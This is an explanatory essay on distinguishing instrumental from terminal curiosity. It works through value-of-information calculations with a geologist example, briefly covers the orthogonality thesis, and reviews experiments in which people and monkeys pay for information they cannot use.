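# How to Tell Curiosity That Serves a Goal from Curiosity as an End in Itself

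## Wanting to know as a means and as an end

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. People have it, many animals act as though they have it, and programmers have written versions of it into software. Suppose a geologist pays for a survey of the rock under a field. She may want the result to decide whether to drill for oil. Or she may just want to know what is down there, and would want to know even if she could not drill. Someone who watches her pay cannot tell which desire she has, because either would be enough to make her pay, and she may well have both.

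Philosophers describe the difference in terms of an agent's goals. They use "agent" for anything that chooses actions based on their expected results, such as a person, an animal, a company, or perhaps a computer program. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Instrumental curiosity* is seeking information because it helps with another goal. *Terminal curiosity* is seeking information because the agent wants the knowledge itself ("terminal" here means "final").

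The idea that people have terminal curiosity is old. Cicero thought that human beings love learning even when they gain nothing from it, and he believed Homer's Sirens drew sailors more by promising knowledge than by singing. Terminal curiosity can also be less high-minded. David Hume noted that some people have an insatiable desire to know what their neighbours are doing, even though nothing in their own lives depends on it.

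Instrumental curiosity, by contrast, needs a use for the answer. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may have little need for knowledge of its own, and that an agent may prefer to know less if learning takes time and effort. His extreme case concerns brainpower rather than information. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain. (Academics, he adds, sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who have just got tenure.)

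### Why anyone needs to tell them apart

Much of the recent argument about final goals concerns artificial intelligence. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not remain intelligent for long. Otherwise a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human being, could in principle care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. We therefore can't assume that such a machine would have scientific curiosity among its final values. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how likely a given method of building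 machines is to produce them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

The *convergence claim* is that sufficiently intelligent agents come to hold knowledge as a final goal, whatever goals they started with. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, defends a similar claim. The essay grants that a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips is logically possible. But it argues that real training and competition are unlikely to produce one, because agents whose goals involve intelligence and a wider understanding of the world will tend to beat agents whose goals do not. On this account, the winners end up wanting more intelligence. That is close to wanting knowledge for its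 own sake, but the essay does not separately argue that one leads to the other.

Both views predict inquisitive behaviour. Better information improves decisions in pursuit of nearly any goal, so Bostrom expects many kinds of agents to value a good deal of information instrumentally. A machine that cared only about paperclips would still have reason to study metallurgy. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which takes the opposing view, concedes that curiosity can show up in an agent's behaviour without being a terminal value. So a machine that reads widely, runs experiments and asks good questions gives us little reason to prefer one view to the other unless there is also evidence that it wants knowledge for its own sake.

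### What information is worth as a means

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives an exact account of how much an agent should pay for information that it wants only as a means. An agent that has to choose now picks whichever action does best on average. An agent that can look first picks an action to suit what it sees. The *value of information* is the expected payoff of choosing after the observation, minus the expected payoff of choosing now:

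V(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U(a) | x] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here X is an observation the agent could make, such as a survey, x is one of its possible results, and P(x) is the probability of that result. An action the agent could take is written a, and U(a) is how well that action serves the agent's own goal. E[…] is the expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The bar means "given", so E[U(a) | x] is the expected value of action a once the agent has seen result x. The symbol maxₐ means that the agent takes the best available action, and Σₓ adds up over all the possible results.

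The two halves of the formula differ in when the agent chooses its action. In the first half, the agent sees a result and then picks its best action, so it may pick a different action for each result. In the second half, it must pick a single action before it knows what is true.

The odds are even that there is oil under the geologist's field. Drilling has a payoff of +100 if there is oil and −60 if the field is dry. Leaving the field alone has a payoff of 0.

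- If she drills blind, she expects ½ × 100 + ½ × (−60) = 20. That is better than nothing, so without a survey she drills.
- If a perfect survey comes first, she drills when there is oil and walks away when there is none. She expects ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.
- The survey is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30.

All of that 30 comes from the dry wells she avoids drilling, because the survey saves her 60 half the time. A favorable result is worth nothing to her in this sense, since she was going to drill anyway.

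Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out this way of pricing information in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal some uncertain quantity. The most a company should pay him is its expected profit with his help minus its expected profit without it. This figure is also a ceiling for real surveys, because no survey can be worth more than perfect knowledge of the same quantity. Howard compared it to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones. In the oil example, a geologist who cares only about money should refuse any survey that costs more than 30.

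Simple subtraction works here because the example treats the geologist as risk-neutral, meaning she cares about the average payoff and not how widely payoffs vary. For agents who do mind risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures that analysts have used, the rise in expected utility (how good the agent considers the outcomes, given its dislike of risk) and the highest price the agent should pay for the information. The two measures can give different results. The examples below use risk-neutral agents, for whom the highest price is V(X).

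Bostrom concludes from the standard model that the value of information is never negative, and that it is zero for anything that will never affect a decision. He also points out that the formula assumes knowledge has no final value, an assumption its users seldom mention. The formula therefore measures the value of instrumental curiosity only. Describing an agent that also has terminal curiosity requires a second term, and that term requires a way to measure how much the agent learns.

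### What an agent learns, in bits

The usual measure of how much someone learns comes from information theory. A *bit* is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The geologist thinks the field is as likely to have oil under it as not, so a perfect survey gives her one bit.

When the answers are not equally likely, the general measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

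H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, p is the probability of each, and log₂ p is the power to which 2 must be raised to give p. For even odds, log₂ ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. If the geologist were already 90% sure that the field was dry, H would be about 0.47 bits, and she would learn on average less than half as much from a perfect survey as she would at even odds. Entropy is highest when every answer is equally likely and falls to zero when the agent is certain.

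*Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy from an observation, or the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. The definition uses an average because a single surprising result can leave an agent less certain than before. For example, the geologist who is 90% sure that the field is dry might use a survey that is right 80% of the time. If it reports oil, her probability of oil rises from 10% to about 31%, and her entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.89. But entropy does not rise on average across the survey's possible results.

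Suppose a second geologist has the same field and the same money at stake, but also values knowledge at 5 per bit, counting only what she learns before she has to decide. The survey is worth 30 to her as a guide to drilling and 5 as knowledge, so she would pay up to 35. Both geologists buy the survey at any price below 30 and neither buys it above 35, so at those prices an onlooker can't tell from their choices which one values knowledge for its own sake.

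That leaves a narrow band of prices in which only the second geologist buys, but the onlooker can learn little from this without knowing what each of them expects to gain and lose. If the first geologist privately believed that a dry well would cost her 70 instead of 60, the survey would also be worth 35 to her, even if she didn't value knowledge for its own sake.

The condition about learning before the decision also matters, because drilling blind reveals the answer too, though it is expensive. Suppose the second geologist also valued finding out by drilling at 5. Without the survey she would drill and learn the answer anyway, so she would get the 5 either way and the survey would be worth exactly 30 to her. The price she would pay for it would not reflect her terminal curiosity, even though that curiosity was real.

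Programmers also make software curious by adding a payoff for knowledge to a payoff for something else. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number set by its designers. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) surveys programs that receive an extra, "intrinsic" reward for such things as novelty or surprise. The main approach is to add the task reward and the intrinsic reward together, each with its own weight. The second geologist is such an agent, with a weight of 1 on money and 5 on bits. If her weight on bits were zero, she would be the same as the first geologist.

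A fixed price per bit is a crude model of wanting to know, because people care about some questions and not others. A geologist fascinated by rock strata may be bored by an equal number of bits about last year's lottery draws. Still, the model is good enough to show that bits don't measure usefulness. The table below gives the figures for less reliable surveys of the same field. The odds of oil are again even, and each survey is equally likely to be right whether or not the field holds oil.

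| How often the survey is right | Information gain, in bits | Most the first geologist would pay | Most the second geologist would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 30 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 22 | 24.7 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 14 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, the survey is right only 60% of the time. After a discouraging report, the chance of oil is still 40%, and drilling is still worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4. The first geologist would drill whatever the result, so she will pay nothing for the survey. The second would pay a little, because she would learn something from it.

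The two measures differ much more in Howard's example, in Howard and Matheson. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

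Yet the uncertainty about the rival bid is not much greater than the uncertainty about the cost. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives about 200 possible rival bids and 100 possible costs, or roughly 7.6 bits against 6.6. Knowing the rival bid is worth so much more because it lets the company bid just below the rival and take the contract whenever the contract looks worth having. Knowing its own cost mainly keeps the company from taking on work at a loss. A company that wanted only profit would pay 27 times as much to learn the rival bid as to learn its own cost, while an agent that wanted only bits would find the two almost equally attractive. When an agent cannot learn everything, what it chooses to learn therefore looks like a better clue to its motive than the fact that it pays to learn something.

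### What an agent wants and how it came to want it

A child who asks why the sky is blue seems to want the answer for its own sake. Children probably have this kind of curiosity in large part because it is useful. Aubret and colleagues report a 2010 proposal by Singh and colleagues that evolution gave animals general motives of this kind because those motives helped them survive. On this account, curiosity brings an animal no immediate advantage, but it leads the animal to pick up skills that are useful later.

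A *built-in drive* is a final desire that evolution or training gave the agent, usually because it tended to help with something else. If curiosity is a built-in drive in children, they want knowledge for its own sake, even though they have this desire because it helped with something else, such as survival. A child can wonder about the colour of the sky without connecting it with survival.

Survival explains why people are curious, but it doesn't follow that curiosity is "really" about survival, as people often conclude. By the same reasoning, people who use birth control would really be trying to have as many descendants as possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists birth control, monasteries and abstract mathematics among the signs that human beings pursue what natural selection left them wanting, not what it selected them for.

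The two answers can also differ within a single life. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time. Whatever their reasons for becoming a parent, the love that follows is not a means of serving those reasons.

An urge can come from within and still serve a further goal. Aubret and colleagues make this point about hunger, which arises inside the animal but sends it out after food. Similarly, a pupil who does her maths homework unprompted because she thinks it will get her a job one day wants the mathematics only as a means. A classmate who does the same exercises because he finds them interesting has terminal curiosity.

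Curious software fits the definition of a built-in drive fairly well. Aubret and colleagues explain that programs mostly fail to learn a task when its rewards are rare. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward for exploring, which makes the program more likely to find the task's rewards. For the designer, the program's curiosity is a means. But the program learns to maximise its total reward, and the reward for novelty counts towards that total whether or not it leads to success at the task. Natural selection did not produce people who care about natural selection, and training may similarly fail to produce a program that wants what its reward measured.

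Land goes further and says that every final value began as a means. The blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value" (hypertrophy is overgrowth). Even if this very broad generalisation is true, a desire that began as a means is no less final once it has become an end. The generalisation also does not establish the convergence claim. If human curiosity is a built-in drive, then at least one intelligent species wants knowledge for its own sake, but a long history in which curious animals left more offspring would be enough to explain that. A machine with a different history might have acquired some other drive instead.

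## Interest in facts that cannot change a decision

An onlooker can learn little about the two geologists' motives from what they would pay for a survey unless he knows what each stands to gain and lose by drilling. One way around this problem is to offer them a fact that neither can use.

Suppose a layer of rock under the field, deeper than any well would go, is equally likely to be red or grey. Its colour has nothing to do with the oil, so whether it is red or grey, the chance of oil is still one half and drilling is still worth 20. The first geologist will drill in either case, so knowing the colour is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 − 20 = 0 to her. The second geologist will also drill in either case, but she values the one bit she would learn at 5. If learning the colour costs 3, only the second geologist will pay for it.

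An observation is *decision-irrelevant* for an agent if the same action is best whatever the agent observes. In the notation used earlier, there is some action a* for which

E[U(a*) | x] = maxₐ E[U(a) | x] for every possible result x.

An observation that cannot change the agent's decision has no value as a means, because the agent will choose a* whether or not it looks. If some possible result would make a different action better, looking does have value, because the agent gains by switching when that result comes up and can keep to its original plan otherwise. So a purely instrumental agent will give up something to learn a fact if and only if the fact could change its decision.

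A decision-irrelevant fact can still be closely related to the agent's goal. The survey that was right only 60% of the time gave the geologist some evidence about the oil, but she would have drilled whatever the result. Someone waiting for a lottery draw may stand to win a fortune, but the result is decision-irrelevant if she has nothing left to decide.

Whether a fact is relevant to a decision depends on what the agent believes. A geologist who thought, wrongly, that the chance of oil was 90% above red rock and 10% above grey would pay up to 22 to learn the colour, the same as for a survey that is right 90% of the time. Her later choices also count. If the colour would help her decide where to drill next year, it is relevant to her, even though it makes no difference to this field.

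An advantage of the test is that an observer can ignore the amounts of money at stake. The colour is worth nothing to the first geologist even if the cost of a dry well rises from 60 to 70 or the oil becomes ten times as valuable. A refusal to buy is harder to interpret. The second geologist would refuse at a price of 6, and a geologist who loves fossils may not care what colour the rock is. Giving the colour away does not help much either, because an agent that cares only about money is indifferent to a free look and may or may not take it. But such an agent has no reason to keep taking free looks when it could just as easily do something else, so a strong and steady preference for them would be some evidence of another motive.

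### Hearing a settled result early

Laboratory experimenters most often make information useless by settling the outcome of a lottery in advance and then selling early news of it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) analysed the choices of 40 staff and students at the University of Melbourne who played a long series of small lotteries. Each lottery gave them an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. During the 18-second wait for the result, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants chose which of two sets the cards came from. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss, while in the other the colours were unrelated to the outcome. Participants were told in the instructions that the computer had already determined the outcome and that their choice of cards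 could not affect it.

The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the trial, and participants paid only if they won. Someone who cared only about money would have no preference when the cards were free and would never choose them at any other price. Participants chose the informative cards on 43.95% of trials and gave up an average of 2.87% of their available winnings. They chose the cards less often as the price rose, but some still paid at 5 cents.

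The 44% figure includes the free trials, which made up a quarter of the total, so someone who took every free look and never paid would have chosen the informative cards 25% of the time. Even if the participants took every free look, they must also have chosen the informative cards on about a quarter of the trials that had a price. Buying every time would have cost only 11.25% of winnings, and the average participant gave up about 30 cents over an hour.

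Bennett and colleagues considered other explanations. If people had bought the informative cards only to work out how the game paid, they should have eventually lost interest, but their choices did not change significantly over seven blocks of trials. People might also have chosen the informative cards because the meaningless ones were boring. To keep participants watching, the researchers occasionally showed a white X in either set, and anyone who did not press a key in time lost a dollar. Participants responded to the X about equally often in both sets, although the researchers acknowledge that the informative cards may still have been somewhat more engaging.

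A second experiment with 40 new participants produced much the same results. People chose the informative cards on 42.89% of trials and gave up 2.75% of their winnings. This time the cards turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, and people bought information more often when it came faster, though speed affected their choices much less than price did.

In both experiments, participants learned at the end of the wait whether they had won, whichever cards they chose, so they paid only to find out a few seconds sooner. Someone who loved knowledge but did not mind when it arrived would not have paid.

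Monkeys also prefer to know early. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes two rhesus macaques trained to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey received a big or a small drink of water, with even odds whichever target it had chosen. One colour led to a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a symbol with a random shape. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%.

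The monkeys gave up no water for this information, so even a tiny practical advantage could have decided their choice. For example, knowing how much water was coming might have helped a monkey get its mouth ready and enjoy the drink more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second task in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water. The monkey's choice determined only whether it also got an informative symbol straight away. Both monkeys still preferred to know at once, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, both switched their choice of colour.

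*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes another version of the task, in which the symbol was informative always, half the time or never, depending on the target. The monkeys preferred targets whose symbols were informative more often. Bennett and colleagues cite experiments in which pigeons and starlings gave up part of their reward for early information that they could not use.

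Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons whose activity tracked how much water a monkey expected. The same neurons became more active when a monkey saw the target that led to information, and the effect was stronger in the monkey that chose information more often. This suggests that the monkeys' brains respond to news about water somewhat as they respond to water itself, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that their experiment cannot determine why the news is rewarding.

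### Accepting pain for an answer

A stricter test would permanently withhold the answer from anyone unwilling to give something up for it. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with 40 participants in *When knowledge hurts*, asking them to accept pain rather than give up money. On each trial, participants saw the two point values of a coin, say 20 and 60, but not which belonged to the red side and which to the blue. To find out, they had to accept a few seconds of painful heat from a device on their forearm. Those who agreed learned which colour was worth more and then saw how many points they had won. Those who refused waited just as long and saw the coin come up red or blue, but never learned how many points it had won them. The points were added to their total either way.

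The researchers adjusted the heat for each person so that it felt like low, moderate or high pain, rated about 5, 10 and 15 on a 20-point scale. The heat for high pain averaged 45.8°C. People accepted less often as the pain increased, but they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They expected to win at most 10 Australian dollars over 96 flips, so they were accepting pain to learn about sums of roughly 10 cents. An agent that cared only about money and comfort would have refused every time. People who volunteer for a pain experiment may mind pain less than most, and the participants could tolerate all of the heat used.

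Participants were more willing to accept pain to find out which prize they had won when the average prize was larger, and also when the gap between the two prizes was larger. Every flip was fair, so finding out always gave them exactly one bit of information, whether the prizes were 20 points apart or 50. The results therefore don't fit the idea that participants valued every bit equally. They seem to have wanted the information more when more was at stake. Larger stakes would also make information more valuable to people who could use it, so the participants were treating useless information a little as if it were useful.

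Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023), in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, used a similar coin game but asked participants to bid between 0 and 5 cents for the result. The computer drew a hidden price at random. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, not the bid, and learned the result. The best bid is exactly what the answer is worth to you, since a lower bid can only lose you an answer you would have been happy to buy. The best bid for someone who cares only about money is therefore zero.

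The researchers analysed data from 67 participants. Before bidding, about half of them had held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and a camera pointed at their face. Their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, but the researchers found no difference between their bids and those of participants who had held a hand in warm water. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a few unpleasant minutes do not easily change how much people want to know.

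### Finding out what might have been

People also want to know about options they turned down, such as the checkout queue they didn't join. *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, 2021) studied this desire with a game in which 150 people inflated cartoon balloons for points. The computer gave each balloon a random safe limit between 0 and 12 pumps, and participants chose the number of pumps in advance. They earned points for every pump if they stayed within the limit, but nothing if they exceeded it and the balloon burst. Afterwards they could ask to see the limit.

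For someone who has just banked her points, the limit is nearly always bad news. Unless she stopped at exactly the right moment, she will find out that she could have won more. The limit also gives her no clue to the next balloon, because, as the instructions explained, the computer drew a new one at random every time. Across five experiments with 30 people each, participants nevertheless asked to see the limit after 46% of the balloons that they banked. The proportion varied with what it cost them:

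| Cost of seeing the limit | Share of banked balloons after which people asked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Rapid key-pressing, when points had no cash value | 56% |
| Rapid key-pressing, when points had a cash value | 46% |
| A 5-second delay | 44% |
| 5 points, when points had a cash value | 18% |

On average, people felt worse after looking than after declining to look, and the more they had missed out on, the worse they felt. Those who felt worse then took bigger risks with the next balloon, which on average made them less likely to bank it.

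Each person played 60 balloons, so seeing the limits might still have helped them improve. The best strategy was to pump six or seven times on every balloon, and participants averaged about five, so someone who had seen enough limits might have learned to pump a little more. FitzGibbon and colleagues simulated players who adjusted to the limits they saw and compared them with players who adjusted only to whether the balloon had burst. Seeing the limits added at most 0.014 points per balloon, when a balloon could earn up to 12, and in some simulations it made players slightly worse off. But participants didn't know these results and may have hoped to learn something useful. Whether the information was decision-irrelevant for them depends on what they expected.

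The researchers dealt with this by repeating the experiment with no future balloons. Each of 361 people inflated ten practice balloons, whose limits they could not see, and then one balloon for real money, at 20 pence a pump, knowing it was the last. The researchers offered to show the limit to the 216 people who banked their money if they would wait 30 seconds for the code they needed to collect their pay. Of these, 153 (71%) chose to wait.

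This was more than the 44% in the earlier experiment that made people wait, even though the wait was now six times as long. If people had mainly wanted to see the limit to do better on the next balloon, fewer should have asked when there was no next balloon. The comparison is loose, since people may get tired of asking over 60 balloons. The 30-second wait was also worth only about 5 pence at the study's basic rate of pay. But the experiment removes the most obvious practical reason for looking. Again, those who looked reported a much larger drop in mood than those who did not.

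The facts in these experiments all concern the participants' own winnings, or the monkeys' own water, which seems an odd place to look for a love of knowledge. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) also reviews experiments with other kinds of fact. People will wait for the answers to trivia questions, and they wait longer when they feel more curious. Some will risk an electric shock to find out how a magic trick works. These cases are closer to what Cicero had in mind, but the knowledge is less clearly useless than the safe limit of a cartoon balloon that has already paid out. A trivia answer might come up in a quiz, and someone who knows how a trick works could perform it.

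### Paying when there is no choice left

The experiments described so far compare useless information with money, time or pain. Another approach is to start with useful information and remove the choice that makes it useful. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) does this with 180 participants who played students applying to two schools. School A was worth 30 Australian dollars to everyone. School B was worth either 40 or 10, with even odds, and students could pay to learn which before they chose.

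A student values School A at 30 dollars, and School B is equally likely to be worth 40 or 10 to her. If she doesn't know which, she should choose A, since B is worth only 25 on average. If she does know, she can choose B when it is worth 40 and A when B is worth 10, for an average of 35. The information is therefore worth 5 dollars to her if she is certain of a place at A. If she has only a 50% chance of a place there, it is worth 2.50, because she can use it only half the time. At a 25% chance it is worth 1.25. If she has no chance, she will go to B whatever she learns, so the information is worth nothing.

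Artemov and Pan measured curiosity by how much people would pay in this last case. About 17% of participants would pay something. This looks low beside the other results, but the lowest price was 20 cents, four times the highest price that Bennett and colleagues charged. Someone who valued the answer at 10 cents would have counted as curious in their experiment but not in this one. The 17% is also a share of people, while the 44% in the card experiment is a share of trials.

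The same people also put a price on information they could use, so the results roughly test whether the two kinds of curiosity add up. The second geologist would pay 5 more than the first for a perfect survey, and also 5 more for the colour of the rock. If real people are like this, those who would pay an extra dollar for useless information should also pay about an extra dollar for useful information. Artemov and Pan found a weaker relationship in the same direction. Each extra dollar that people would pay for useless information went with about 44 cents more for information in an earlier part of the experiment, where the information was usually useful. Measuring curiosity with a single question would tend to make the relationship look weaker than it is, so the simple additive model is not necessarily wrong.

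Confusion could produce much the same pattern. Someone who had misunderstood the game might pay for information in every round, whether or not she could use it. The participants who scored higher on curiosity also tended to be further from the best price for useful information. Artemov and Pan also found that people made mistakes even when they knew their exact chance of admission. So the 17% probably includes some people who paid because they hadn't realised that the answer was useless.

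### What it means when someone pays

If a participant knows that an answer cannot affect her winnings but gives up some of them to get it, she is not simply trying to win as much as she can. The results rule out, for many people, the idea that they want information only for its use in the task. The pain study and the single balloon are particularly hard to explain that way. Participants in the pain study could do nothing with the answer except know it, and those given a single balloon had no more balloons to play.

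But the experimenter controls only the payoffs within the task. Unlike the first geologist, who wanted only money, real participants have other motives too. They might expect the answer to be useful outside the laboratory, want to end the suspense, or have a habit of finding things out that usually serves them well. Any of these could lead someone who doesn't want the knowledge for its own sake to pay for a fact that is useless in the game.

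An experimenter can be fairly sure which facts will help a student win 20 cents in the next half-minute. It is much harder to identify facts that could never help an agent with large ambitions that it expects to pursue for many years. Bostrom's paperclip-maker, for example, will need ore, so even the colour of a layer of rock might be useful to it one day. If it spent resources to learn the colour, we would have to show that it did not expect to use the information for mining before concluding that it valued the knowledge for its own sake.

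## Hidden use, feelings and inherited drives as rival explanations

Someone who pays for a fact that seems useless may be planning to use it later, or trying to manage her feelings while she waits for a result. In both cases, she wants the fact only as a means. An inherited habit of finding things out is different, because the habit might simply be a desire to know things for their own sake.

### Facts that may be useful later

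Suppose a fact has a 0.1% chance of one day saving an agent 500. The fact is worth 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 to the agent today, so an agent that cares only about its savings should buy it for 0.4, even though it will probably never use the fact. If the agent buys 1,000 such facts, it spends 400 and expects to save 500, although on average only one of them will be useful. If the facts are independent, there is a 37% chance that none will be. Someone who watched this agent for years could wrongly conclude that it collected useless facts for their own sake.

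An agent of this kind should give up more to learn a fact when it is more likely to need the fact, or when more depends on it. It should give up nothing once it has no decisions left to make. It should not mind waiting for the fact, as long as it gets it in time to use it.

Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, use the idea of preparing for future needs to work out what people should be curious about. They imagine an agent that earns a reward whenever it meets a situation and knows the right response. The *need probability*, pₖ, is the chance that situation k will come up, and cₖ is the chance that the agent already knows how to respond. The value of everything it knows is then

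V = Σₖ pₖ · cₖ

which is its chance of getting the next situation right. Dubey and Griffiths assume that each encounter with a situation teaches the agent less than the one before, so that cₖ = 1 − e^(−hₖ) after hₖ encounters. They define curiosity about k as the rate at which V rises with further encounters:

curiosity about k = pₖ · (1 − cₖ)

So the agent should be most curious about things it is likely to need and does not yet know. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of knowing one foreign word and a 90% chance of knowing another. If she is equally likely to need either, she should be eight times as curious about the first. If she is ten times as likely to need the second, she should be slightly more curious about that one, even though she is more likely to know it already.

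Things we have met many times are often things we will meet again. If need probability rises in proportion to past encounters, the formula implies that the agent should have little curiosity about the completely unfamiliar or the thoroughly familiar, and most where it has about a 63% chance of knowing the answer. If past encounters don't predict future needs, the agent should be most curious about whatever it knows least. Some psychologists had held that curiosity is an attraction to novelty, and others that it is strongest when people already know a little. Dubey and Griffiths argue that either pattern can be the best policy, depending on the environment.

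Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 298 people recruited online, who read 40 trivia questions and rated how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were of knowing it. Participants could then reveal any of the answers, waiting 10 seconds for each, before taking a quiz on ten of the questions that paid 8 cents per correct answer. One group knew that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to appear in the quiz, while the other knew that every question was equally likely. Dubey and Griffiths report that, as they had predicted, the relation between confidence and curiosity depended on how the quiz questions were chosen.

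This shows that people can aim their questions at what they will need. But the quiz answers were worth money. In the second group, each question had a one in four chance of coming up, so an answer a participant didn't know was worth about 2 cents. Someone who loved trivia for its own sake might still have tried to earn the money. The theory is also about what curiosity is good for, and Dubey and Griffiths make no assumptions about the mental process behind it. A person could follow the formula by calculating her future needs, or just by finding the right things interesting.

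The coronavirus pandemic let researchers study curiosity about facts that might matter a great deal. In *Rational Curiosity and Information-Seeking in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Abir, Marvin and colleagues collected data from 5,376 people in the United States between March and May 2020. Participants read questions about the virus, trivia questions ("Which state has the zip code 12345?") and questions about household tips. They could skip each question or wait 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds for the answer. The task lasted the same time whatever they chose, so they could not finish sooner by skipping.

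People waited more often for answers that participants had judged useful. The odds that someone would wait nearly doubled for an increase of one standard deviation in a question's usefulness. Raising the wait from 4 seconds to 16 cut the odds by more than half. A week later, people also remembered the useful answers better. Those who worried more about the pandemic were more willing to wait for answers about the virus, as we should expect if people want information they may need.

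But the worried participants were also more willing to wait for the trivia and household tips, even though concern about a virus does not make knowing a zip code more useful. Abir and colleagues suggest that people use a rough shortcut: when they urgently need one kind of information, they expect more value from information in general. People who were generally anxious, rather than worried about the pandemic, waited less for all kinds of answers.

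The study is correlational, and participants may have called a question useful partly because it interested them, though they weren't justifying their own choices, since they rated a different set of questions from the ones they had been offered. If curiosity does follow usefulness, people may want useful facts as tools, or they may have a desire to know for its own sake that is strongest where knowledge tends to be useful.

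Later use explains interest in health advice well and interest in trivia passably. It does much worse at explaining why people in some lotteries gave up winnings to hear a result a few seconds early. They were going to learn the result anyway, and a fact that might help next year will help just as much if it arrives 18 seconds later. People who pay to hear it sooner seem to care about what those 18 seconds are like for them.

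### Suspense and anticipation

Early news can make a wait more pleasant by ending the uncertainty, which many people dislike. It can also give a winner time to look forward to her prize, which economists call savouring. People who want relief from suspense should want news most when they are most uncertain, whether it is likely to be good or bad, while those who want to savour a prize should seek news when they expect it to be good.

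Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, fit such feelings into a general scheme. They propose that people decide whether to seek information by weighing how it could affect what they do, how they feel and how they think. *Instrumental utility* is the expected benefit to action, as when a car buyer looks up safety ratings. *Hedonic utility* is how much better someone expects to feel if she knows than if she doesn't, which gives a student who thinks she did well in an exam a reason to want her mark. *Cognitive utility* comes from information that concerns things a person often thinks about and connects with much else in her understanding of the world. All three can be negative, so the scheme can also explain why people sometimes prefer not to know.

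Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the scheme in five studies with 543 participants. In the first, people imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" and "unreliable". They said how much they would like to see each rating, how useful it would be, how they would feel if they saw it or never saw it, and how often they thought about the trait. All three kinds of utility helped predict what people wanted to know, with roughly similar weights. A model with all three fitted the answers of the 80 people analysed better than any of 13 alternatives.

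The average doesn't show the large differences between people. Feelings were the dominant motive for 27.5% of participants, thinking about the trait for 26.25% and usefulness for 20%, while the rest had no clearly dominant motive. So an experiment might find that people respond on average to both usefulness and feelings, when some respond mainly to usefulness and others mainly to feelings.

None of these measures picks out terminal curiosity. Cognitive utility comes closest, but someone may think about her intelligence all the time because she is worried about it. The hedonic measure has a deeper problem. Getting what you want tends to feel good, so people who want to know something for its own sake will usually expect to feel better if they find out. A mother waiting to hear that her son's plane has landed will be relieved when she hears it has. But she wants him to be safe, and she would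 not accept a sedative instead. Similarly, a curious person may expect to enjoy an answer without wanting it for the enjoyment.

Golman et al., in *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, explain why someone might expect news to improve her mood even though she doesn't know whether it will be good or bad. They argue that finding something out affects people more than suspecting it, because news draws their attention. Suppose looking forward to a prize she is sure to get is worth 1 to her, and having no prize to look forward to is worth 0. If she has an even chance of winning, early news gives her ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. If looking forward to the even chance is also worth 0.5, early news adds nothing. But if she can't properly look forward to a prize she may not get, the even chance might be worth only 0.25, and early news then adds 0.25.

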